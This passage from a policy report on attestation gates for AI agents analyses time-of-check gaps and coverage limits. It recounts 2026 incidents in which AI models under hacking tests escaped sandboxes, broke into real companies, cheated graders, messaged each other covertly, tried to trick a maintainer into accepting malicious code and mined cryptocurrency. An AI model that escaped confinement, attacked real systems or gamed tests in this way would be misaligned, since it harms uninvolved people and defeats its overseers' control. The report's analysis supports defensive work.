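The ProVerif results are also limited to servers that prove their condition to clients. In a network gate, the machine asking for admission is often the client, so the gate's designers would need to analyse that case separately.

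### How long can a change go unseen?

A correct report from the right machine describes only the machine's state when it was measured. If something changes just afterwards, the verifier won't detect it until the next check, a delay called the time-of-check gap.

Suppose checks happen every T minutes, each one detects any change, and a change occurs at a random moment. A change that occurs x minutes after a check goes unseen for T − x minutes. Since x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, the change goes unseen for T/2 minutes on average and T minutes at most.

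In Aylward's AI Governance and Accountability Protocol, the interval depends on the agent's risk tier. The last column assumes an agent that takes one action per second.

| Tier | Time between checks | Average time unseen | Longest time unseen | Actions in the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal risk | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 43,200 |
| T1, low risk | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1,800 |
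| T2, medium risk | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 150 |

The two highest tiers have "continuous" and "real-time" checks, but the draft doesn't specify how often they run. Even if they ran every second, an average of half a second would pass between a change to the system and the next check.

Blocking the agent takes longer than detecting the change. The authority publishes its quarantine list every 15 minutes, which adds an average of 7.5 minutes if the publication times are unrelated to the check times. For a T2 agent, which is checked every five minutes, the total delay therefore averages 10 minutes and can reach 20. Checking it every minute would reduce the average only to 8 minutes, so it would be better to publish the list more often.

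Agents in these three tiers may also work offline, so the limits in the table hold only if other services refuse an agent whose liveness token has expired.

An attacker wouldn't choose a random moment. Someone who knows the timetable can make a change just after a check and undo it just before the next. If the change leaves no trace in a TPM register or a log, the checks will never find it. Random timing makes this harder. Suppose checks are equally likely at every moment and happen once every T minutes on average. The chance of catching a change that lasts d minutes is then:

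1 − e^(−d/T)

Random checks an average of five minutes apart have about an 18% chance of catching a one-minute change, compared with zero for fixed checks that the attacker can avoid. However, a permanent change goes unseen for an average of T, the mean interval between checks, instead of T/2, because some of the random intervals are long. A gate could combine regular checks with occasional surprise ones, and Aylward's draft includes random integrity challenges.

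Mihalcea would like attestation to show whether each later change follows a policy the verifier accepts, but knows of no current system that can do this. More frequent checks reduce the risk of a malicious change between checks, but the draft concludes that this risk "cannot be entirely eliminated".

### A fresh check before an important action

The gap matters most when an agent is about to do something hard to reverse. Mihalcea's draft therefore proposes operation-triggered attestation, in which an agent must send new evidence over the existing connection before it makes a payment, changes a configuration or runs a privileged command. The evidence should cover whatever affects the agent's behaviour at that moment, such as its enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions.

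Suppose a T2 agent passes its regular check at noon, and someone changes its permissions a minute later. At 12:03 the agent tries to send $50,000. With regular checks alone, the payment goes through, because the next check isn't until 12:05. With operation-triggered attestation, the bank holds the payment and requests fresh evidence, which shows the new permissions. If the evidence takes 100 milliseconds to arrive and the bank acts on it at once, the longest possible gap between check and payment falls from five minutes to about a tenth of a second.

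The evidence should also include a hash of the payment, so the agent can't pass the check for one payment and then send another. The bank has to refuse the payment if no evidence arrives. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the check just by blocking the reply.

Someone still has to decide which operations are important. A coding agent could leak a company's program a few lines at a time, in requests that each look trivial. Requiring a fresh check before every request would cover these too, but it would add delay and reveal more about the machine, and it would help only if the cause of the leak appeared in the evidence.

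### The same program with different instructions

Many changes never appear in the evidence, however often the verifier requests it. *TPM-Attest* (2026) presents a cheat-detection system for Linux games. The system measures program files when the programs start, so it can't detect code inserted into a program's memory later, a limit the paper's tests confirmed. A verifier that checked such a program every second would receive the same approved hash each time, and the change would go undetected until something other than the measurement revealed it.

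AI agents make the problem worse because much of what determines their behaviour isn't program code. Besides the model and software, an agent's next action depends on its system prompt, its tools, the notes it has saved and the text it has just read, all of which can change while the program's hash stays the same.

| What changes | Example for the coding agent | What a gate could do |
|---|---|---|
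| System prompt | Someone deletes the instruction to ask before running commands | Include the prompt's hash in the report |
| Tools | An outside code-search service starts returning altered code | Hash local tools and require attestation from remote ones |
| Memory | The agent saved a false note last week about where to send backups | Record the source of each note, and clear notes from untrusted sources |
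| Retrieved data | A file in the repository contains hidden instructions | Restrict what the agent can do after reading untrusted text |

Prompts and tools are the easiest things to measure, because a company can approve them in advance, as in Agent Trust Infrastructure. Attestation can show which program a remote tool runs, but the data the tool returns may still be false.

Memory and retrieved data have no single correct value. The agent's notes are supposed to change as it works, and nobody can approve the hash of a web page before knowing which page the agent will read. A gate could record the hash of everything the agent reads, which would help investigators, but the hashes wouldn't show whether the text contained a malicious instruction.

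Attestation evidence can leave out the AI model. For T2 agents, Aylward requires a hardware-signed report containing the hash of the agent's supervising kernel, but the model runs outside that kernel. If an operator replaced the model without the human review that the protocol requires, the kernel's hash would not change.

Adding the model's hash to the T2 report would fix that omission, but it wouldn't protect against hidden instructions in a file. To handle those, the kernel has to limit what the agent can do. For example, it could block connections to new destinations once the agent has read a file from outside the company, and ask a person to approve any exception. The verifier can then use attestation to confirm that the approved kernel and its rules were loaded, without having to predict how the model will respond to every file.

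## What happened when AI systems under test were meant to be confined?

In 2026, several limits on what AI models could reach failed, and models got into the computers of real companies. Most of the failures happened during tests of hacking skills. The testers gave a model a target to break into and a hidden piece of text to find there, usually inside a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. They also switched off some of the safeguards that customers get, to measure the most the model could do.

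News reports disagree about whether misconfiguration or security flaws were to blame, partly because these intrusions had two steps. A model had to get out of the sandbox, which is the step that matters most for a network gate, and then get into somebody else's computer. It could do the first through a connection someone had left open by mistake and the second by exploiting a security flaw.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

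OpenAI's sandboxes for these tests had no direct internet access. They could reach one internal service, which fetched software packages from the internet for them. The design depended on the service doing nothing else, but agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it and used its connection to reach the internet.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they went online to look for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. OpenAI (2026) found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. It also found that they had entered four accounts on four other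 services, using credentials that anyone could find online.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, although agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader also checked how a model had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. The difficulty of the test also contributed to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each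 other as well as from the internet, but they communicated by leaving messages in the same package service.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Agents reached the internet through the service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some forbidden access at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, closing the routes to the internet that it knew about, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got online again by another route.

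Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last hostile action came on 13 July, about four and a half days after the first, and followed the security team's decision to cut network access. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network on 19 July. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

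OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. A day earlier, it had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed.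 Because the barrier was misconfigured, the models didn't have to break anything to get out.

A fourth incident turned up in August, while Anthropic was collecting records for the evaluator METR. The first search had missed it.

| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | The model attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
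| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took user data and deleted records | In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, then a security company's database | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

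The January incident, which involved Opus 4.6, went undiscovered for at least six months. The earliest of the other three happened in April, so it went undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. Anthropic later decided it had relied too much on what the models said. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most replays. The open connection that let the models get out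 therefore only partly explains why they attacked.

In a similar case, Meta told Fortune (2026) in August that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. A statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular. The vulnerability was in another company's systems, so the model again did not defeat the barrier around it, which was misconfigured. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems.

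Google's Gemini broke into protected systems three times in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google said the model stopped each time after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. Willison notes that Google knew about the intrusions in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

The same testing company appears in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Outside testers are an appealing choice to run a safety check because they don't work for the developer. But if a few approved testers examined everyone's models, one configuration error could affect many developers at once.

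### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not block internet access when it tested Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the models access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and assumed that they would use it only for that. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run.

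In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant. Some prompts contained errors that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. Those errors can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

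The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

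The evidence about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is thinner because it comes from two secondhand accounts, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published their own findings. Both accounts rely on Frontier Security, a US research firm. The firm said in early August that the model had escaped a sandbox developed by the UK institute, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and reports no direct harm. It also places the tests in the UK, perhaps because the sandbox was developed there. If the summary is right, this barrier was also misconfigured, and the model exploited the flaw.

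The Alibaba case happened during training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported in March on a paper by researchers affiliated with the company. Their agent, ROME, had used computing power meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which the protection against incoming connections did not prevent. The known harm was to the researchers' own computing budget.

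Alibaba Cloud's firewall issued security alerts, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The researchers first thought an ordinary fault or an outside attack had caused them, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. After the alerts kept recurring, the team compared the alert times with the training records and found that they matched the agent's activity.

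### How long did discovery take?

| Case | State of the barrier | Time to discovery | Who or what discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 8 July | Defeated | 11.5 days | OpenAI's security monitoring. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion on its side |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Misconfigured | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic's review of old test records |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Misconfigured | At least 6 months | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR |
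| Meta | Misconfigured | Not known | Not known |
| Google | Probably misconfigured | Up to 3 months | Not known |
| AISI | Absent | About 3 days | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Moonshot | Probably misconfigured | Not known | Reported by Frontier Security |
| Alibaba | Outgoing connections not blocked | Not known | Alibaba Cloud's firewall |

Discovery took days when somebody was monitoring the network, and weeks or months when the developer had to search old records. Anthropic might not have searched its records at all if OpenAI hadn't published its own case. These cases suggest that independent monitoring shortens discovery, but they are few and differ in other ways. AISI's agent drew attention by using an anonymity network, and an agent that sent only ordinary web requests might have gone unnoticed for longer.

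The table also makes discovery look quicker than it is, because it can't include incidents that nobody has found yet. Those will have longer delays than incidents that happened at the same time and have already been found. Nor can it include incidents that a company found and kept to itself, as Google did at first.

Another advantage of network monitoring is that it doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably.

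Monitoring a model's reasoning can still give an earlier warning than monitoring its network traffic. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since studied the incident closely and improved its monitoring.

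### From the alert to the shutdown

OpenAI's tool raised its alert on 27 June, one day after agents had taken over the package service. The people who received the alert misjudged it, and the test continued despite the fast detection.

On 19 July the response was better but still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, and by 15:59 they had full control of the server beneath their software. They created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, whereas AISI took no more than an hour over the same step. Much of the serious damage to OpenAI's own systems that day therefore happened after its monitoring had raised the alert.

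OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33 on 19 July, about two hours before the agents read the passwords and keys. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it is the right default for a gate because losing some computing time is better than risking harm to people who never agreed to take part in the test.

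### Would attestation have made a difference?

These systems were all in ordinary test environments, which had no attested gate and weren't designed to prove their condition to an outside party, so the cases don't show how often such a gate would fail. They do give some idea of which failures attestation could have caught.

A hash check would probably not have caught the problem at OpenAI at first. The package service was running its normal software, which contained the flaws, so its hash would have matched the approved value. After taking over the service in June, agents installed their own add-ons, and a new measurement might have revealed those if it covered add-ons as well as the main program.

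The check would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests if the report had included the network settings and the verifier had required a closed network. But it would have missed it if someone had computed the approved value from the same misconfigured machine. An ordinary test of whether the sandbox could reach an outside address would have found the mistake without any special hardware.

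A safety check before connection would have let AISI's agents through, because the policy allowed them online. The barrier worked as AISI had specified, and the agents misused a permitted connection.

These cases don't establish a general rate of escape either. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's involved 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. Every agent in AISI's test had open internet access, whereas Anthropic's figure covers runs in which the model might have obtained it. Both sets of tests also asked models to hack and ran without the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. An office agent with those protections would probably attack far less often than the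 models in these tests, but there are far more office agents.

### What the laboratories changed

On 20 July, OpenAI initially cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes and removed their package service. Its new design forbids high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. Two separate barriers enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster of computers it runs on, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to give that work internet access. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

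Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and has since resumed them under new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default a sandbox has no internet access, and testers must confirm this before every evaluation. They also have the model try to break out under close supervision beforehand, and check that the task has a solution. Prompts must now tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. A monitor watches each run for violations. Anthropic asks outside testers to follow the same rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking.

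Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox. The original mistake was therefore not isolated, and the rule about checking before every evaluation may be the most useful of the changes.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. These changes make the evaluations less realistic, since AISI had opened the connection to see what the models could do under an attacker's conditions.

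Newer models also cross boundaries less often. Anthropic built a simulated test that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. But a 30% rate of harmful actions is far too high for a laboratory to rely on the model's restraint. If each run independently had a 30% chance of a harmful action, ten runs would have about a 97% chance of including at least one.

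## Which systems and connections would the gate not cover?

A gate checks only the systems that have to pass through it, so it can protect very little even if the specification is adequate, every attestation report is true and nobody can get around the enforcement point. Someone can still run an unapproved AI system at home, on an ordinary internet connection that has no gate. An AI system with no connection of its own can also affect a network through a person or program that has one.

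### Systems that never enrol

A gate is especially hard to apply to open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI explains that a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once it has published the model's parameters. Users can also remove the safeguards and run their copies on private machines that nobody monitors.

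These models are not far behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap was roughly unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published in November, matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three simulated networks.

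Barry gives a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. CAISI's judgment is consistent with the other findings, because models improve a great deal in half a year.

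If these gaps persist, a gate that covered every closed model and no open ones would delay unchecked use of a given level of hacking ability by about half a year. The largest open models need expensive servers, but smaller models later reach the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less.

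A gate would also miss existing hardware and hardware abroad. Checks built into new chips don't affect accelerators that companies already own, and a national law doesn't bind operators in other countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A rule that covered every accelerator in the United States would miss more than a quarter of the total, and an operator needs only a tiny part of that to run one model. Official records of where the chips are may also be wrong. In another issue of the newsletter, Stewart (2026) mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

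Someone who steals a closed model's parameters can run them outside the gate. The stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so it could even pass a gate that checked only which model was running. To block the copy, the gate would also have to check who operated the machine.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC said attackers were using automated hacking software, originally designed for authorised security tests, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). An API is the interface through which other programs use a model on a company's servers.

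An attacker who downloads an open model never has to prove anything about it. Resold access may be to an approved model on its developer's own servers, with the right hash and good test results. Attestation of the server would not reveal that the customer is the problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen access keys powering an autonomous hacking tool, which criminals sell on forums. To stop this, the model's developer would have to notice the theft or recognise what the customer was doing.

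Attackers don't always need the newest model or much skill. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards on older models such as DeepSeek are easy to overcome. Johnson reports that one attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina as a target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the NCSC saw were new. The agency thinks good security practice can prevent nearly all of these AI-driven attacks. Repairing a known flaw protects a server from every attacker who would have used it, whatever model they have. Against attacks like these, such repairs would protect servers more than a gate that the attackers never have to pass through. The NCSC adds that the automated attacks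 are easy to detect for now, but that future tools may be stealthier.

### One network or the whole internet

An office network has one owner, who can put an enforcement point at every entrance, but the internet consists of tens of thousands of networks with different owners. Most computers that offer public services on the internet accept requests from anyone, as a shop's website must. If one internet provider refuses to connect an unverified AI system, the system's operator can try another provider or another country.

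A host could demand attestation itself, but if it checks only visitors that identify themselves as AI agents, an unverified agent can pose as a person using a web browser. If it checks everyone, it turns away people whose computers can't produce a suitable report. Attestation is therefore more practical for services with a limited number of known customers, such as a bank's payment system, than for public websites.

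If a share *p* of services requires attestation, an unverified system can still access the other 1 − *p*. The benefit of attestation depends on which services require it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 services, ten account for 80% of the harm an AI system could do, and the other 990 share the remaining 20% equally.

| Services that demand attestation | *p* | Share of possible harm behind the gate |
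|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary services | 1% | 0.2% |
| The ten most dangerous services | 1% | 80% |
| All 990 ordinary services | 99% | 20% |

Ten well-chosen services achieve about 400 times as much as ten ordinary ones, and four times as much as all 990 together.

The table treats each service as a separate source of harm, but several companies often sell the same service. If 20 companies offer a dangerous service and each independently has a 90% chance of requiring attestation, there is an 88% chance that at least one doesn't require it. An attacker may need only one such company, so nearly all of them would have to require attestation.

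Partial adoption works better against a plan that needs several services. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, terrorists need a design program, processors, a DNA synthesiser and drones. If each had a 50% chance of being behind a gate, independently of the others, the chance that all four were open would be about 6%. But this assumes one supplier of each. With 20 suppliers of each, the terrorists could probably find an open one at every stage.

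### Access through someone else

People can bring the output of an unchecked AI system onto a network even if the system itself never connects. An engineer might ask an offline model to write a program and then install that program on a company's server. The gate can check the server and the engineer's laptop, but it can't check the model, which stays offline. It also can't check the model when people follow the model's advice about whom to pay or which settings to change.

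An admitted agent can also be the intermediary if it reads text from an unverified model and acts on it. Agents further down a chain of requests may face no check of their own. The damage depends on what the admitted agent has permission to do. The NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries warn of agents with overly broad access to external systems, data and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

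A permitted service can also connect systems that a developer meant to keep apart, as the package service did in OpenAI's tests. Nobody can close every indirect route without making the AI system useless, because its output has to reach someone. People who review that output can make the system safer, as the maintainer did in AISI's tests by refusing malicious code. But an employee who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may hardly read them. A sensible rule is to treat an unverified model's work like work from an unknown outsider, and to review a program before installing it even if a trusted colleague submits it.

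### Protecting the most dangerous services first

To deal with incomplete coverage, Omohundro proposes putting the checks on the equipment that could do the most harm, such as DNA synthesisers, military hardware and drones that could spread dangerous substances. He would give priority to checking any action with even a remote chance of causing human extinction.

This approach doesn't require AI systems to enrol. Omohundro expects many groups with different intentions to build open AI systems, and points out that some people already remove the safety features of commercial models. A DNA synthesiser that checks each order against a rule would refuse a forbidden sequence whether the order came from an approved agent, a stolen model or a person following a model's advice.

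For a small number of dangerous machines, this is more promising than verifying every AI system that might contact them. It still requires nearly every manufacturer to take part and someone to replace or modify the machines already in use. It also does little for the ordinary organisations in the NCSC's account. An attack on a hospital's booking system could harm patients, but it would not involve any equipment on a list of extinction risks.

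### Concentrating on large data centres

Another possibility is to apply the gate where developers train the most capable models and run them at large scale. There are far fewer large data centres than computers that could run a small model. If the figures are right, the United States and China together could cover about 82% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined whether countries could check each other's compliance with such rules. They concluded that verifying rules about computation in data centres isn't possible today, but would probably become possible after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, because mobile devices are hard to monitor and armies don't want rivals to inspect them.

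Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The rules would then have to cover small data centres too, which makes concentrating on large ones less appealing.

Data-centre rules are also of little use once a developer has published a dangerous model. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Rules aimed at large users of computing power would not apply to spending this small.

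A safety check for open-weight models would therefore have to come before publication, and current oversight doesn't reliably provide one. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk, but as of August 2026 it reportedly didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Refusing to let developers publish model weights would have drawbacks. Organisations can run open-weight models without sending private data to a developer, and some safety research requires access to the parameters. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers can change tactics within a week, faster than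 a hospital can.

### Checking the action instead of the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an organisation let agents plan freely but give them no power to carry out high-risk actions on their own. Independent authorities would have to confirm certain facts before each such action. Institutions already treat professionals this way. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions, but nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning.

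Salfeld-Nebgen calls the confirmations attestations, though they describe facts such as a valid licence, not the state of a machine. One example concerns an agent that wants to install a new feature on a company's live servers:

1. The agent declares its intention to a central program, the hub. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of three statements that the agent must collect.
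2. One service reports the results of automated tests, a second reports on code review and a third reports on a security scan. Each signs its result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent takes the statements to the hub, which checks that all three are present, genuine, current and meant for this request.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, and there must be at least two approvals, no unresolved comments and no critical or high-severity security flaws.
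5. If the request meets the rule, the hub installs the feature or gives the agent permission for that one action. It also records the decision in a log that makes later tampering evident.

The signatures and the identifier keep the agent from forging statements or reusing old ones, as signatures and nonces do in hardware attestation. The hub doesn't have to identify the agent's model, so the method can cover open-weight and stolen models. It would also cover an engineer who submits a program written by an offline model, if the company requires people to go through the hub too.

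Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. Somebody has to decide which actions are risky enough to need this method, and the rule may be wrong. The hub can confirm who signed a statement but not whether it is true. An early expiry time shortens the time-of-check gap but doesn't close it. Collecting the statements takes time, so the method doesn't suit high-volume routine work.

The services can also report accurately and still miss the danger. If the agent wrote both the feature and its tests, the testing service may correctly report that every test passed. The two reviewers are then the main defence against a deliberate flaw that the scanner doesn't recognise.

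A harmful plan can consist of steps that are each legitimate. If a rule allows payments of up to $1,000, for example, 50 permitted payments can move $50,000. The hub could limit the total only if it linked the payments, and other plans would have no obvious total to check. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that people review unusual patterns. The paper includes a proof-of-concept program but no tests against attackers.

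Partial adoption also limits this proposal, because the hub controls only actions that can't happen without it. A company can require changes to its own live servers to go through the hub by giving only the hub the credentials to make them. But if one of those servers has an old, unpatched flaw, an attacker may be able to change it without credentials.

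## Who would run the gate, and what would it cost?

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub enforces whatever rule its owner gives it, so whoever writes the rule controls what agents can do. Every gate gives somebody this kind of power. A verifier needs only a few milliseconds to check a signed report, but mistakes, outages and lost privacy could do far more harm than that delay.

### Four powers

A gate creates four separate powers:

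1. Writing the safety specification, which decides what counts as safe enough.
2. Approving reference values, which decides which versions of a program or model pass.
3. Issuing and revoking certificates, which decides whose signed statements a verifier believes.
4. Ordering disconnection.

The second can matter as much as the first, even though it sounds like clerical work. Suppose the developer of a coding agent fixes a security flaw, and the approver takes three weeks to add the new version's hash to the list. Until then, customers must keep using the flawed version or lose access. An approver that sells a competing agent has a reason to delay such updates.

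On an office network, the company can reasonably hold nearly all the power over the gate, because it owns the network and bears most of the harm from its own mistakes. A gate for a whole country or the internet has no obvious owner.

| Possible holder | What it is best placed to do | Conflict of interest | What its failure could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supply the hashes of its own releases | Earns money when its models pass | Every gate that trusts it accepts an altered model |
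| Cloud provider | Disconnect a customer's agent | May sell models that compete with its customers' | All its customers lose access at once |
| Chip maker | Certify its own processors | Gains when a gate rejects older or rival chips | A leaked key discredits a whole generation of chips |
| Regulator | Write the specification | May favour national companies or punish critics | One wrong order applies across the country |
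| International body | Check that countries apply the same rule | Its members want to protect their own companies and secrets | Deadlock leaves an outdated rule in place everywhere |

The chip maker is the hardest holder to replace, because nobody else can certify that a key was created inside its chip. A gate can limit this dependence by accepting chips from several makers.

Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from a pass. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* points out that new US state laws on chatbots still leave providers to check themselves. Washington's law, for example, forbids techniques that manipulate minors into continued use, but the operator evaluates whether its own model complies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers of the most advanced models to engage at least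 one qualified independent evaluator. That is an improvement, but a developer could still pick a lenient evaluator if the choice is left to it.

A regulator is more independent but may lack staff. Only 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office were working on AI safety in the months before the office gained its full powers, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Those 40 might manage to assess the few most capable models, but they could not approve every new version of every agent.

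For an international body, secrecy is the main obstacle. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a country must reveal information to show that it is complying, but believes that doing so makes it less secure. They suggest a data centre that all sides have verified, where computers could check sensitive evidence without showing it to the other governments.

Dividing the four powers among different organisations would be safest. A single organisation that held all four could write a rule that its critics' software fails, refuse to approve a corrected version and disconnect the critics, without any outsider having seen the evidence. Dividing the powers makes approval slower, so a gate would need a quick procedure for security fixes.

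### Objections to compulsory attestation

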